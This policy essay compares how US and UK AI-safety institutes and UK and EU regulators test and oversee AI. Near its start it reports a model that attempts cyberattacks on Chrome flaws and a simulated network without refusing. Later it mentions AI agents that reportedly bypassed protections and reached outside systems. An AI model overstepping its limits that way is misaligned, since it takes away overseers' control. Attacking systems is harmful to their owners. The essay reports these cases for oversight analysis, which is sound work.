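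ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn the flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best downloadable model at hacking, scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

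The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models that are best at hacking. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten tries.

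The institutes called their results preliminary. They combined their cyber tests into a single score, on which an extra 400 points means ten times better odds of solving a task, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's score had a wider margin of error than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

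The institutes named the Chinese models but not the American ones. In 2025 the center had published the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4 by name, so it had become less open about American models, even when it used them for comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but readers couldn't compare them with the American models' safeguards because the institutes had switched those off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

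The Kimi K3 report makes the security explanation for the halt less convincing. It showed that a model anyone could soon download was able to attack small, weakly defended networks and would not refuse to try. That information could be at least as useful to criminals as a report on an American model whose developer can block misuse. But the report also warned potential victims, and AISI, as a joint author, may have pressed for publication.

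### The British and American institutes compared

| | AISI | The US center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million by June 2026, with another £120 million announced in October | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a two-year loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as the center | Less than a third as many as AISI |
| Public reports on named American models in 2026 | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | None in NIST's August list |
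| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | NIST, with staff reporting informally to the White House |

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ, mainly in what they count as the center's money. Associated Press counts the center's $10 million annual allocation and puts its budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer adds $5 million, one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund spread over two years. That brings the center's total to $15 million, and Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much.

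The two comparisons imply similar budgets for AISI: $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million). At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million. The eight-to-one ratio is the better guide to the center's lasting resources, because the loan covers only two years.

By Transformer's figures, AISI also has up to about twice as much money per employee, and can spend some of it on computing power. Its larger budget and staff probably help explain why it finds more vulnerabilities. The center had published reports on a small budget until officials told it to stop, so the difference in resources doesn't explain the halt.

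### What the innovation mandate explains

The halt is weak evidence against the innovation mandate, since it came a year later and the officials who ordered it were worried about security. Some of those most interested in American innovation wanted the center to do more. OpenAI urged the government to strengthen the center a week before the *Journal* revealed the halt, and Budd argued that publishing the center's research would help American companies compete.

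Officials could have had more than one motive. A halt on reports also spares American developers embarrassment, whether or not anyone intended that. If protecting developers had been the main aim, they would probably have welcomed a weaker center, but OpenAI opposed one. OpenAI may have wanted better testing more than it wanted publicity, so its position doesn't settle what officials intended.

The halt shows more clearly how little independence the center had. Cairncross and his colleagues could stop it from publishing without changing its mission or asking Congress, and it had no legal right to refuse. AISI has no such right either, so it could lose its freedom to publish just as quickly.

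The contrast between the center's reports on Chinese and American models is better evidence that promoting innovation weakened its protective work. The contrast began before the halt, and we would expect it if the center's staff or superiors wanted to help American companies. But the difference lies more in what the center published than in what it tested, since private testing of American models continued and expanded. Rivalry with China could also have produced the contrast without an innovation mandate, because a government that cared only about military security would still have wanted to expose flaws in Chinese models and keep quiet about flaws in American ones.

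### Whether closeness to the White House could help

The decisions on Mythos and Fable somewhat support the view that the center would gain from being closer to the president. Its officials might have had more influence if they had worked beside Cairncross and Kratsios. AISI received more money three months after it moved into the prime minister's office.

The benefit depends on how much reporting the centre gives up in return. The earlier calculation of how testing leads to a fix assumed that testers report a danger with probability 0.9 and that somebody acts on the report with probability 0.5. If political pressure cut the probability of reporting to 0.6, the probability of action would have to rise to 0.75 to make up for it. If it cut the probability of reporting to 0.4, even certain action would not be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that influence can compensate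 for a moderate loss of candour but not for a severe one.

Private reports can still matter, because the White House can act on findings that the public never sees. But customers and Congress can't act on those findings or check whether the White House ignored a warning. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions publicly. He thought the administration's focus on national security was overshadowing AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

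By November the center still had no permanent director and had received no increase in its annual allocation. It was also moving closer to a president who had called warnings about AI a "hoax". The export controls on Anthropic show that his administration will sometimes act against an American developer, so a center that his officials trusted could still do useful work. But its staff would have to give unwelcome findings to some of the officials who had stopped its public reports.

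## Whether growth duties have changed how UK regulators treat AI

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, unlike AISI and its American counterpart, can fine companies, and ministers can't tell them to drop a case. Signs that pressure for growth has made these regulators more lenient would therefore count against the third view, that powers and independence matter more than the mandate.

### What the growth duty requires

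When a regulator has regard to growth under section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, it must in particular consider the importance of acting only when needed and of acting proportionately. The duty therefore matters mainly when officials are deciding whether to intervene, and they still judge for themselves what is "needed".

Regulators must also have regard to the government's statutory guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), which rules out pursuing growth at the expense of necessary protections. In *Government Response to: Smarter Regulation*, ministers wrote that regulators would weigh growth while "upholding consumer safety and protections". Neither document explains how officials should decide a case in which growth and protection conflict.

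The growth duty took effect on 29 March 2017. According to the *Explanatory memorandum for the Growth Duty statutory guidance*, it applied to more than 50 regulators, including the ICO, before the government extended it to most of Ofcom's functions on 21 May 2024. With the CMA, ministers have relied mainly on the strategic steer. In January 2026 the National Audit Office was still asking the government to say publicly which regulators the duty covers (*DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*).

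The auditors also found that the business department had never monitored how regulators carried out the duty, so it could not assess the effect. Nearly three-quarters of the regulators they surveyed said they were taking specific actions to implement it, but this was self-reported. The ICO had the duty for almost eight years before the political pressure of 2025, and the government kept no record of whether the duty changed any of the ICO's decisions.

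### What ministers have asked for since 2024

In October 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told an investment summit that he would make regulators take growth as seriously as the investors in the room did. On 24 December he and two other ministers wrote to the leading regulators asking for proposals. The ICO (2026) replied in January 2025 with a programme of commitments and sent the government an update a year later. techUK's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026) lists a single set of rules for developing and using AI, a better sandbox and a review of which low-risk online advertising could go ahead without users' consent. The list does not include a promise to investigate less. The ICO estimated that it had generated £233 million of value for British businesses in five years, and techUK asked how it reached that figure.

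The CMA had a harder time. In January 2025 the government replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said Bokkerink had recognised that it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission. Ministers published a draft steer for the CMA in February and the final version in May. They asked it to support growth and investment, and to avoid duplicating work when agencies abroad were already dealing effectively with a global market.

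Parliament was more careful with the ICO, whose principal objective under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust. Innovation and competition rank lower, among the matters the ICO must have regard to where relevant, along with crime, national security and the need to give children specific protection. In January 2026 ministers wrote to the ICO again, asking for a plan by the end of May to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO answered with plans for a code of practice on AI, guidance on AI agents and help for consumers.

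In 2025 the government gave Ofcom a statement of its priorities for online safety, which Ofcom must have regard to. One priority was technology and innovation, but ministers mostly meant technology that makes online services safer. Of the three regulators, Ofcom has faced the least direct pressure to be lenient with AI companies.

The government then decided that these measures were not enough and, in May 2026, announced a Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would give a list of leading regulators a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their important core function". City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda* reports that ministers would also gain a statutory power to issue steers and define what growth means for each regulator. The government's examples were Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health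 and Safety Executive, none of which is a main regulator of AI.

### The AI Growth Lab

Of the proposals, the AI Growth Lab could have changed protection most directly. The government's October 2025 plan was for an economy-wide sandbox in which it could temporarily relax or suspend particular rules while companies tested AI products under supervision. It said it would leave some protections unchanged, including consumer rights and safety rules.

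The government itself said its plan for an AI Growth Lab needed an act of Parliament, as Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* pointed out in March 2026. That June, ministers launched an advisory version, starting with legal services. The ICO and three legal regulators help companies understand existing rules and look for unintended barriers. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and legal requirements "will remain the same", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*.

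So far the lab has relaxed no rules. The bill could still create the stronger version, since the government said in July that the bill would include sandbox powers (Department for Business and Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*). In September the new chancellor, John Healey, kept a plan for powers to help businesses test technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)).

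### The CMA's AI decisions

The CMA reviewed several deals in which a large technology company invested in an AI developer or hired its staff, and it blocked none of them. The dates of these reviews matter more than their outcomes for judging whether growth duties changed how the CMA treats AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The CMA clears Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up |
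| September 2024 | It finds that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic falls outside the merger rules |
| November 2024 | It reaches the same conclusion on Google's partnership with Anthropic |
| January 2025 | The government replaces the CMA's chair |
| March 2025 | The CMA finds that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI falls outside the merger rules |
| May 2025 | Ministers issue the final steer |
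| October 2025 | The CMA gives Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets it impose special rules of conduct |
| January 2026 | It proposes that publishers should be able to keep their content out of Google's AI summaries |

Only the Microsoft and OpenAI decision looks suspicious. The CMA had been examining the partnership since December 2023 and closed its inquiry six weeks after the change of chair. Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, drew attention to the timing and to Gurr's past at Amazon.

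But the reasoning resembled that of the earlier decisions, and the CMA could have reached the same result without the growth agenda. British merger law applies only when one company gains a certain degree of influence or control over another, and when the target is big enough in Britain or the deal creates or adds to a large enough market share. The CMA thought Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to control it. In the same week that the government replaced Bokkerink, Microsoft also stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, which weakened the case that it was in control.

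The Google decisions count against the claim that the steer made the CMA timid. Five months after receiving it, the CMA used new powers on Google, one of the world's largest AI developers, and included the AI summaries and AI mode in its search engine. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep that exclusion under review. Proposals can be weakened before they take effect, so the final rules Google has to follow are better evidence than the CMA's January proposals.

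Competition policy is an unusually easy test of a growth mandate, though, because restraining a dominant company can itself promote growth. The think tank IPPR argues in *Bottleneck Britain* that AI will be a great economic opportunity for Britain only if the gains spread beyond a handful of companies. Newspapers that lose readers to AI summaries are also businesses, so an official told to favour growth has no obvious reason to side with Google against them, and may have a reason to side with the newspapers.

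Consumer protection is a harder test, since strict rules on a new product can slow its sales. In March 2026 the CMA published guidance telling businesses that consumer law covers their AI agents' actions just as it covers their staff's, and that breaches could bring large fines (Black (2026), in *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*). The CMA (2026) repeated the point on 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, and added that such agents could offer consumers significant benefits. The legal standard hasn't weakened, but issuing guidance is easier than enforcing the law. A mandate would do its damage later, when the CMA has to decide whether to fine a company that ministers want to keep investing.

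### The ICO on training data and facial recognition

The ICO allows a cleaner comparison, because it set out its position on AI training shortly before Starmer's letter and again almost two years later.

In December 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that developers who collect personal data from the web had to show that this was necessary, because they could, for example, license data from publishers who had collected it openly. It warned that developers might struggle to meet the legal test of whether their interests outweigh people's rights, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024).

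In October 2026 the ICO published the results of its supervision of the largest developers. The standard it applied was at least as demanding. The ICO expected evidence that processing was necessary, including an analysis of less intrusive options such as synthetic data, and a vague purpose such as "improving AI products" was unlikely to be enough (TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026)). Developers couldn't use the technical complexity of their models as an excuse (Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*).

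The ICO picked 11 AI developers to supervise based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The problems it found among them were missing evidence of necessity, thin assessments of safeguards and privacy notices that users would struggle to follow. Ten of the 11 made changes or promised to, and the supervision ended without a fine. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* suggested that a sceptic might ask what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

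The ICO also conceded that developers' current training methods make it technically hard to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government (ICO). A regulator that finds a law unworkable ought to tell ministers, who can ask Parliament to change it. But the ICO could also have started with an enforcement case and let the courts decide. Going to ministers instead is what one would expect from officials who don't want to halt a growing industry.

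The ICO already preferred negotiation before ministers asked it for growth, so the ten commitments look more like continuity than a retreat. In 2024 it closed its case against Snap's chatbot without a penalty after the company improved its risk assessment. That year Meta and LinkedIn paused AI training on British users' data when the ICO raised concerns, and Meta resumed within months after making it easier for people to object. ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) presents such interventions as successes.

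Its record on biometrics supports the same conclusion. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition to check employees' attendance. It had also imposed a £7.5 million fine in 2022 on Clearview AI, an American company that built a database of faces from online photographs. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO lacked jurisdiction. The ICO continued its appeal during the months of growth letters and won in October 2025. However, Clearview brought Britain few jobs and little investment, so the government had little reason to object.

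Outside AI, there is one sign of softer regulation. In 2025 the ICO considered announcing that it was unlikely to enforce the consent rules against some low-risk advertising, which would have relaxed a rule before Parliament had changed it. By early 2026 the plan had disappeared from the ICO's update, and Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* raises the possibility that a plan to change the law had replaced it. Of the ICO's responses to the growth agenda, this came closest to giving up protection, but the ICO seems to have dropped it in favour of the more proper route of changing the law.

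### The Grok investigations

In January 2026, users of the social network X were creating sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO announced on 7 January that it had contacted both companies. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. In February, the ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering the use of people's data and the safeguards in Grok's design.

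Neither regulator hesitated to open a case over Grok, which is some evidence against the view that growth duties make regulators reluctant to do so. But ministers also wanted action. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, urged Ofcom to move quickly and said she would support it if it decided to have X blocked. The case therefore can't show whether Ofcom would take on an AI company over ministers' objections.

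The results have been slow. By mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had gathered evidence with its formal powers but had not issued even a provisional finding. It had also narrowed the investigation, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children, without making a finding on them, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. The ICO's investigation was still under way on 31 October (Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026)).

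Ofcom did get changes to the separate Grok app without a ruling, even though gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images there. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, stopped people from using the app to make images of real people in revealing clothing, and later blocked British users from making or viewing pornographic images in it. The gaps exist because Parliament wrote the act for social networks and search engines and it fits chatbots badly, not because of a growth duty.

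Restrictions agreed in this way may not hold. Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In May, under another agreement with Ofcom, X promised to review reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average. Its first figures met the target, but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X was taking the illegal material down. X had improved what the agreement measured, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described in their example of the builder.

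Ofcom has acted more quickly against smaller companies. Its first five fines under the Act went to AVS, Itai Tech, 4chan, Im.ge and Kick Online Entertainment, with Kick fined £800,000 (Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*). Itai Tech ran a site that used AI to undress people in photographs, so Ofcom has already punished at least one AI service. Ofcom also opened a case against Novi, which runs companion chatbots, over its age checks (GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*).

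The contrast between X and these firms could mean that Ofcom is gentler with companies that matter to the economy, or that large companies have good lawyers and complicated products. A site with no age check is an easy case, but to prove that X broke the law, Ofcom has to examine how X assessed risks, handled complaints and moderated content, and then give the company a full chance to reply.

### Whether clear rules and fast decisions serve both aims

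The regulators deny that they are trading protection for growth. They say clear rules and quick decisions help honest companies invest and help the public, since companies that know the rules are more likely to follow them. The ICO told the government that it had two aims for AI, public trust and legal certainty for business (Linkomies, in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*). When the Growth Lab opened, the ICO (2026) called supporting responsible AI innovation "a priority and a duty".

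This defence works best for guidance. On 16 November 2026 the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents and set out what they expected of companies launching them (DRCF (2026)). Meta launched Muse eight days later. A company that learns the rules before a launch can build them into the product cheaply, and its customers get a safer version from the first day.

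The regulators have done less well on speed, at least in the Grok case, where nine months without a provisional finding helped neither X nor the people in the images. Clarity and speed also don't help growth when a regulator decides that a product must come off the market. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee recognised this in May 2026 in *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*. It wanted faster decisions, but it also wanted the government to say how regulators should balance growth against protection, and to give them "political cover" if the government wanted them to accept more risk. The National Audit Office had similarly found that the Treasury wanted regulators to be less averse to risk without saying how much risk it would accept.

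Without that cover, a regulator has reason to be cautious about both innovation and enforcement, because ministers may blame it for mistakes in either. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026), two veterans of British government and finance, think that most of the pressure is still towards too much regulation, because governments face constant demands for new rules while the costs fall on businesses and the public instead of on departments' budgets. If they are right, a weak growth duty faces much stronger pressure to regulate, and has probably changed few AI decisions.

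### Whether removing a chair matters more than a duty

Critics of the government reply that the real danger came from Bokkerink's removal as chair, not from the wording of a duty. They argue that officials had little to fear from a duty that nobody monitored for years, but that every regulator's board understood what happened to him and would not forget it, whatever guidance said about necessary protections.

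Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, answered the charge in a speech in February 2026. She said that Parliament had put the CMA's independence in statute and that she and the new chair were fully committed to it. Taking government policy into account, she said, "should not be confused with improper political influence". But she also described a change of mindset, in which the CMA would pursue competition "in service of national priorities" such as growth (Cardell (2026), in *The role of modern competition policy in an uncertain world*). Both critics and defenders could cite the speech. The CMA's statute gives it wide discretion over its cases and remedies, so a change of mindset can alter those choices without anyone interfering in a particular decision.

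The order of events slightly complicates the critics' case. In November 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, Cardell promised that the CMA would do more for growth and rethink its approach to mergers. The CMA had begun to change after a speech by the prime minister, much as the FSA's chairman responded to Tony Blair in 2005. Bokkerink's removal may therefore have sped up a change already under way. It may also have influenced other regulators more than the CMA, but that would be nearly impossible to detect, because a case that a nervous board decides not to open leaves no public record.

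Ministers could influence the ICO in the same way. It has been changing from an office headed by one commissioner into a commission with a board, and ministers appoint the board's non-executive members. Those appointments may affect its AI work more than the innovation duty in the act that sets up the commission.

### What so few cases can show

Growth duties and steers did not stop British regulators from acting against large AI companies. The CMA's Google decisions and both Grok investigations came after those pressures began, which is enough to reject the strongest version of the critics' claim.

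These cases are too few to detect a milder effect. A regulator that used to fine companies in 30% of its AI cases would have about a 17% chance of imposing no fines in its next five, even if its attitude had not changed. The ICO dealt with all ten of its developers in one programme, so a single decision to seek commitments could account for all ten outcomes. The growth instructions also overlapped, so nobody could separate their effects. An ICO official deciding how to treat Meta in 2026 had to consider the growth duty, the new statutory duties and two letters from ministers.

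No UK regulator has yet had to decide whether to enforce the law against an AI company that ministers are courting. X's case doesn't test this, because ministers were angry with the company. A breach by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would, and the ICO has made enquiries with Anthropic and OpenAI about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems.

A decision on X would still be useful. Slaughter and May found that Ofcom's first four fines followed its published guidance on penalties, so outsiders can judge any fine for X against the same guidance. If Ofcom finds against X and sets a fine well below what the guidance suggests, it will have to give reasons, and readers can check whether growth is one of them.

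## Whether the EU AI Act's innovation duties weaken its enforcement

British growth duties let regulators decide how much weight to give growth, but the EU AI Act is more specific in one setting. When national authorities supervise a firm in a regulatory sandbox, Article 57 requires them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". Article 70 also requires these authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

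Officials can usually obey both articles. To be impartial, they must not favour one firm over another, but they can still prefer lawful choices that help products reach the market. The harder problem comes after the sandbox, when an authority that advised a firm has to judge whether the firm's product breaks the law.

### What Article 57 asks of officials

Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. It can run its own, share one with other countries or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. The amended article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, lists five aims: legal certainty, the exchange of good practice, innovation and competitiveness, learning by regulators, and faster access to the EU market. Protecting the public is not a separate aim, although officials must help participants identify risks to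 health, safety and fundamental rights.

The instruction to support innovation is stronger than a have-regard duty but narrower. It covers only discretionary decisions about a particular sandbox project, and officials can't use it to excuse a firm from the law. Article 57 contains no instruction to treat firms outside the sandbox leniently.

An innovation duty can still affect how officials use their discretion. Under Article 57, they may suspend a test if no effective remedy for a significant risk is possible. If a firm proposes a fix that has an even chance of working, officials could defend either stopping the test or letting it continue. An official who cared only about safety might stop it until the firm had proved the fix, while one instructed to support innovation has a reason to let it continue under closer supervision.

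The European Commission's *Article 70* lets one authority perform several tasks if it stays impartial. A country can therefore have the same officials run the sandbox and carry out market surveillance, which means checking products on sale and ordering firms to correct or withdraw those that break the rules.

### A hiring tool from application to sale

Suppose a Dutch start-up with 30 employees has developed software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such tools as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 a new one must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The start-up applies to a sandbox in September 2027.

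Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the detailed rules for sandboxes must ensure that authorities choose participants by fair and transparent criteria and answer applicants within three months. Small firms pay nothing to take part, apart from exceptional costs, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 62* gives priority to those with an office in the EU. If the authority admits a firm, they agree on a plan for what the firm will develop and test, and for how long.

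The start-up wants to train its software on job applications that employers have kept, but the sandbox won't help much with this. The European Commission's *Article 59* allows firms to reuse personal data collected for other purposes only if their product serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas, such as health, energy or public services. Private hiring isn't one of them, so the start-up needs another legal basis. Even projects that qualify must keep the data isolated and delete it afterwards, and the European Commission's *Recital 140* confirms that people keep their other data protection rights.

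The start-up may, however, use sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin to look for bias if it shows that this is strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work.

Next, the start-up tests the tool on real applicants at two companies, with safeguards agreed with the authority. The results show that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. Officials advise the start-up to remove employment dates from the data. It does, but the tool can still infer a break from an applicant's graduation year and number of jobs, and nobody checks for this.

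When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and what both sides learned. It also provides written proof of the completed activities if the start-up asks. Market surveillance authorities must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, also presents the exit report as a way to reach the market faster.

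For a hiring tool, there may be little assessment to speed up. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own systems. The sandbox officials could therefore be the only outsiders to examine the tool before employers buy it. That makes the sandbox more valuable as a safeguard, but it also means that no one else is likely to catch what the officials miss.

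A year later, a trade union finds that the tool still disadvantages mothers. The authority can order the start-up to correct or withdraw the tool, because taking part in a sandbox doesn't remove those powers. But each earlier step has made it harder for the authority to be strict.

| Stage | What the authority did | How this could limit it later |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Chose the start-up over other applicants | A failure would reflect badly on its choice |
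| Plan | Agreed on what to test | It shares responsibility for any test the plan left out |
| Guidance | Advised removing employment dates | It can't fine the start-up for a breach if the protection for firms that follow guidance applies |
| Exit | Wrote a report on the results | Other authorities must take the report positively into account |
| Sale | Received evidence of discrimination | Acting on it means admitting that its advice was incomplete |

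Only the rules on fines and exit reports legally limit the authority. The other limits are reputational, like those on a body that finds a fault in a product it has promoted.

### How far the protection from fines goes

Authorities cannot fine a sandbox participant for breaching the AI Act if it kept to the sandbox plan and terms and followed their guidance in good faith. If a data protection authority also took an active part and gave guidance, the participant is exempt from fines under data protection law too.

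Article 57 doesn't say clearly how long the protection lasts. It could be read to cover only breaches during the sandbox, or to let a firm rely on the guidance for as long as the firm follows it. A firm could also appeal to a general principle of EU law that protects expectations created by an authority's precise assurances, although courts rarely accept this argument when the assurance itself was unlawful.

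The protection is worth much less to a small firm than to a large one. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. The protection could therefore save a start-up with a turnover of €4 million at most €120,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save up to €300 million.

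The loss of deterrence is therefore small while sandboxes mainly serve start-ups, which would probably fear an order to withdraw their only product more than the fine. If large companies joined, the same rule would give up a much stronger sanction. Article 57 allows them to join because it gives small firms priority but not exclusive access.

Participants remain liable for damage they cause to others during the experiment. A rejected applicant could therefore sue, but would have to find out that the tool had treated them unfairly and then prove it. Few applicants know how an employer ranked them, so liability is a weak substitute for an authority that looks for discrimination.

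A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. *Article 60*, as amended and published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk uses such as hiring and AI in many regulated products. The firm must submit a test plan, but The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* notes that 30 days of silence from the authority counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit decision. If the authority has too few staff, a test could therefore go ahead without anyone there having read the plan.

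Article 61 generally requires testers to get people's freely given, informed consent before testing. This may be hard in hiring, because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. In a sandbox, officials can at least ask how the employer will treat people who refuse.

### The AI Office's double role

National authorities supervise the start-up because it built its tool on another company's model. If OpenAI built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that tool instead.

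The Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The department also funds AI research and helps European companies adopt the technology. When the Commission launched the Office in 2024, it set up units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, and others for innovation policy and for research in AI and robotics. The officials who enforce the rules therefore have the same superiors as those who promote the industry.

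Article 70's duty of independence applies only to national authorities, so it doesn't settle this conflict. The EU treaties require the Commission to be independent of governments and companies, but they don't make the AI Office independent of the Commission's own industrial policy. To fine a developer, the Office's officials need a decision from the Commission, which has promised to make Europe a leader in AI.

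The effect of the innovation duties on enforcement probably depends on which developer the AI Office is investigating. Promoting European AI gives the Commission more reason to spare Mistral, a French developer, than OpenAI or Google. Action against an American company could help its European competitors, much as American reports on Chinese models help American developers. A case against Mistral would therefore be the better test of the Office's independence. American companies are protected in another way, because the Commission has to consider how the US government would react.

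The Office's double role grew in 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI, such as Grok on X, that is built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, fine companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

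The Omnibus also allows the Office to open a sandbox for the same systems. The innovation chapter's references to national authorities then apply to the Office "where relevant", which presumably includes the instruction to support innovation and the protection from fines. The Office could advise a company on its chatbot and then be unable to fine the company for following that advice.

Small firms get priority in this sandbox too, but few of them develop both a general-purpose model and a product based on it. The most likely applicants are large developers and platforms, for which the protection from fines is worth the most. The Commission plans to open the sandbox from 2028, so it still has time to limit what participants gain.

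Three rules make leniency by the AI Office easier to detect. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months, saying what it intends to do or why it won't act. When a company offers commitments to end a case, the Office can make them legally binding and fine the company for breaking them. The Office must also publish these decisions and its findings on breaches, and name the companies. British officials have no comparable duty to explain to another authority why they did not act against an AI company.

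These safeguards are weaker before a formal case begins. The Office can settle a problem informally, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons for refusing a national authority's request. Under the Omnibus, the Office is to have adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the EU's annual budget can still fund too few engineers.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

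The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
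| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on sale must mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. Without the delay, firms would have had to guess what compliance meant, and in some places no authority would have been ready to check. Governments could have avoided much of this by preparing better, so the delay is partly a failure of capacity. It also gave industry relief it had asked for.

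Whatever the motive for the delay, the loss of protection is more certain than any effect a sandbox might have. People who apply for jobs, loans or public benefits will lack the high-risk rules' protection for 16 months longer than planned, although discrimination and data protection law will still protect them.

The grace period extends this gap for some products. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The start-up in the example would lose this advantage by waiting to finish the sandbox, while a less careful competitor could sell early and avoid both the sandbox and the rules.

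The Omnibus also extended relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees and stay within limits on turnover or assets. They can use simplified technical documents and now face the lower of the two maximum fines for breaches of the high-risk rules. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €4.5 million. The higher maximum still applies to practices that the Act bans.

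Many small and medium-sized firms can also use a simpler quality management system, which only the smallest businesses could do before. The trade association ACT had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), it welcomed the Omnibus for addressing several of its members' concerns.

How much harm a product can do doesn't depend on the size of its maker. A start-up with 30 employees can sell a hiring tool that screens a million people. Simpler paperwork may do no damage if officials can still find what they need in it, and the law requires small firms to meet the same level of protection. Lower fines for small firms are harder to defend on those grounds, because they reduce the penalty for serious breaches as well as minor ones.

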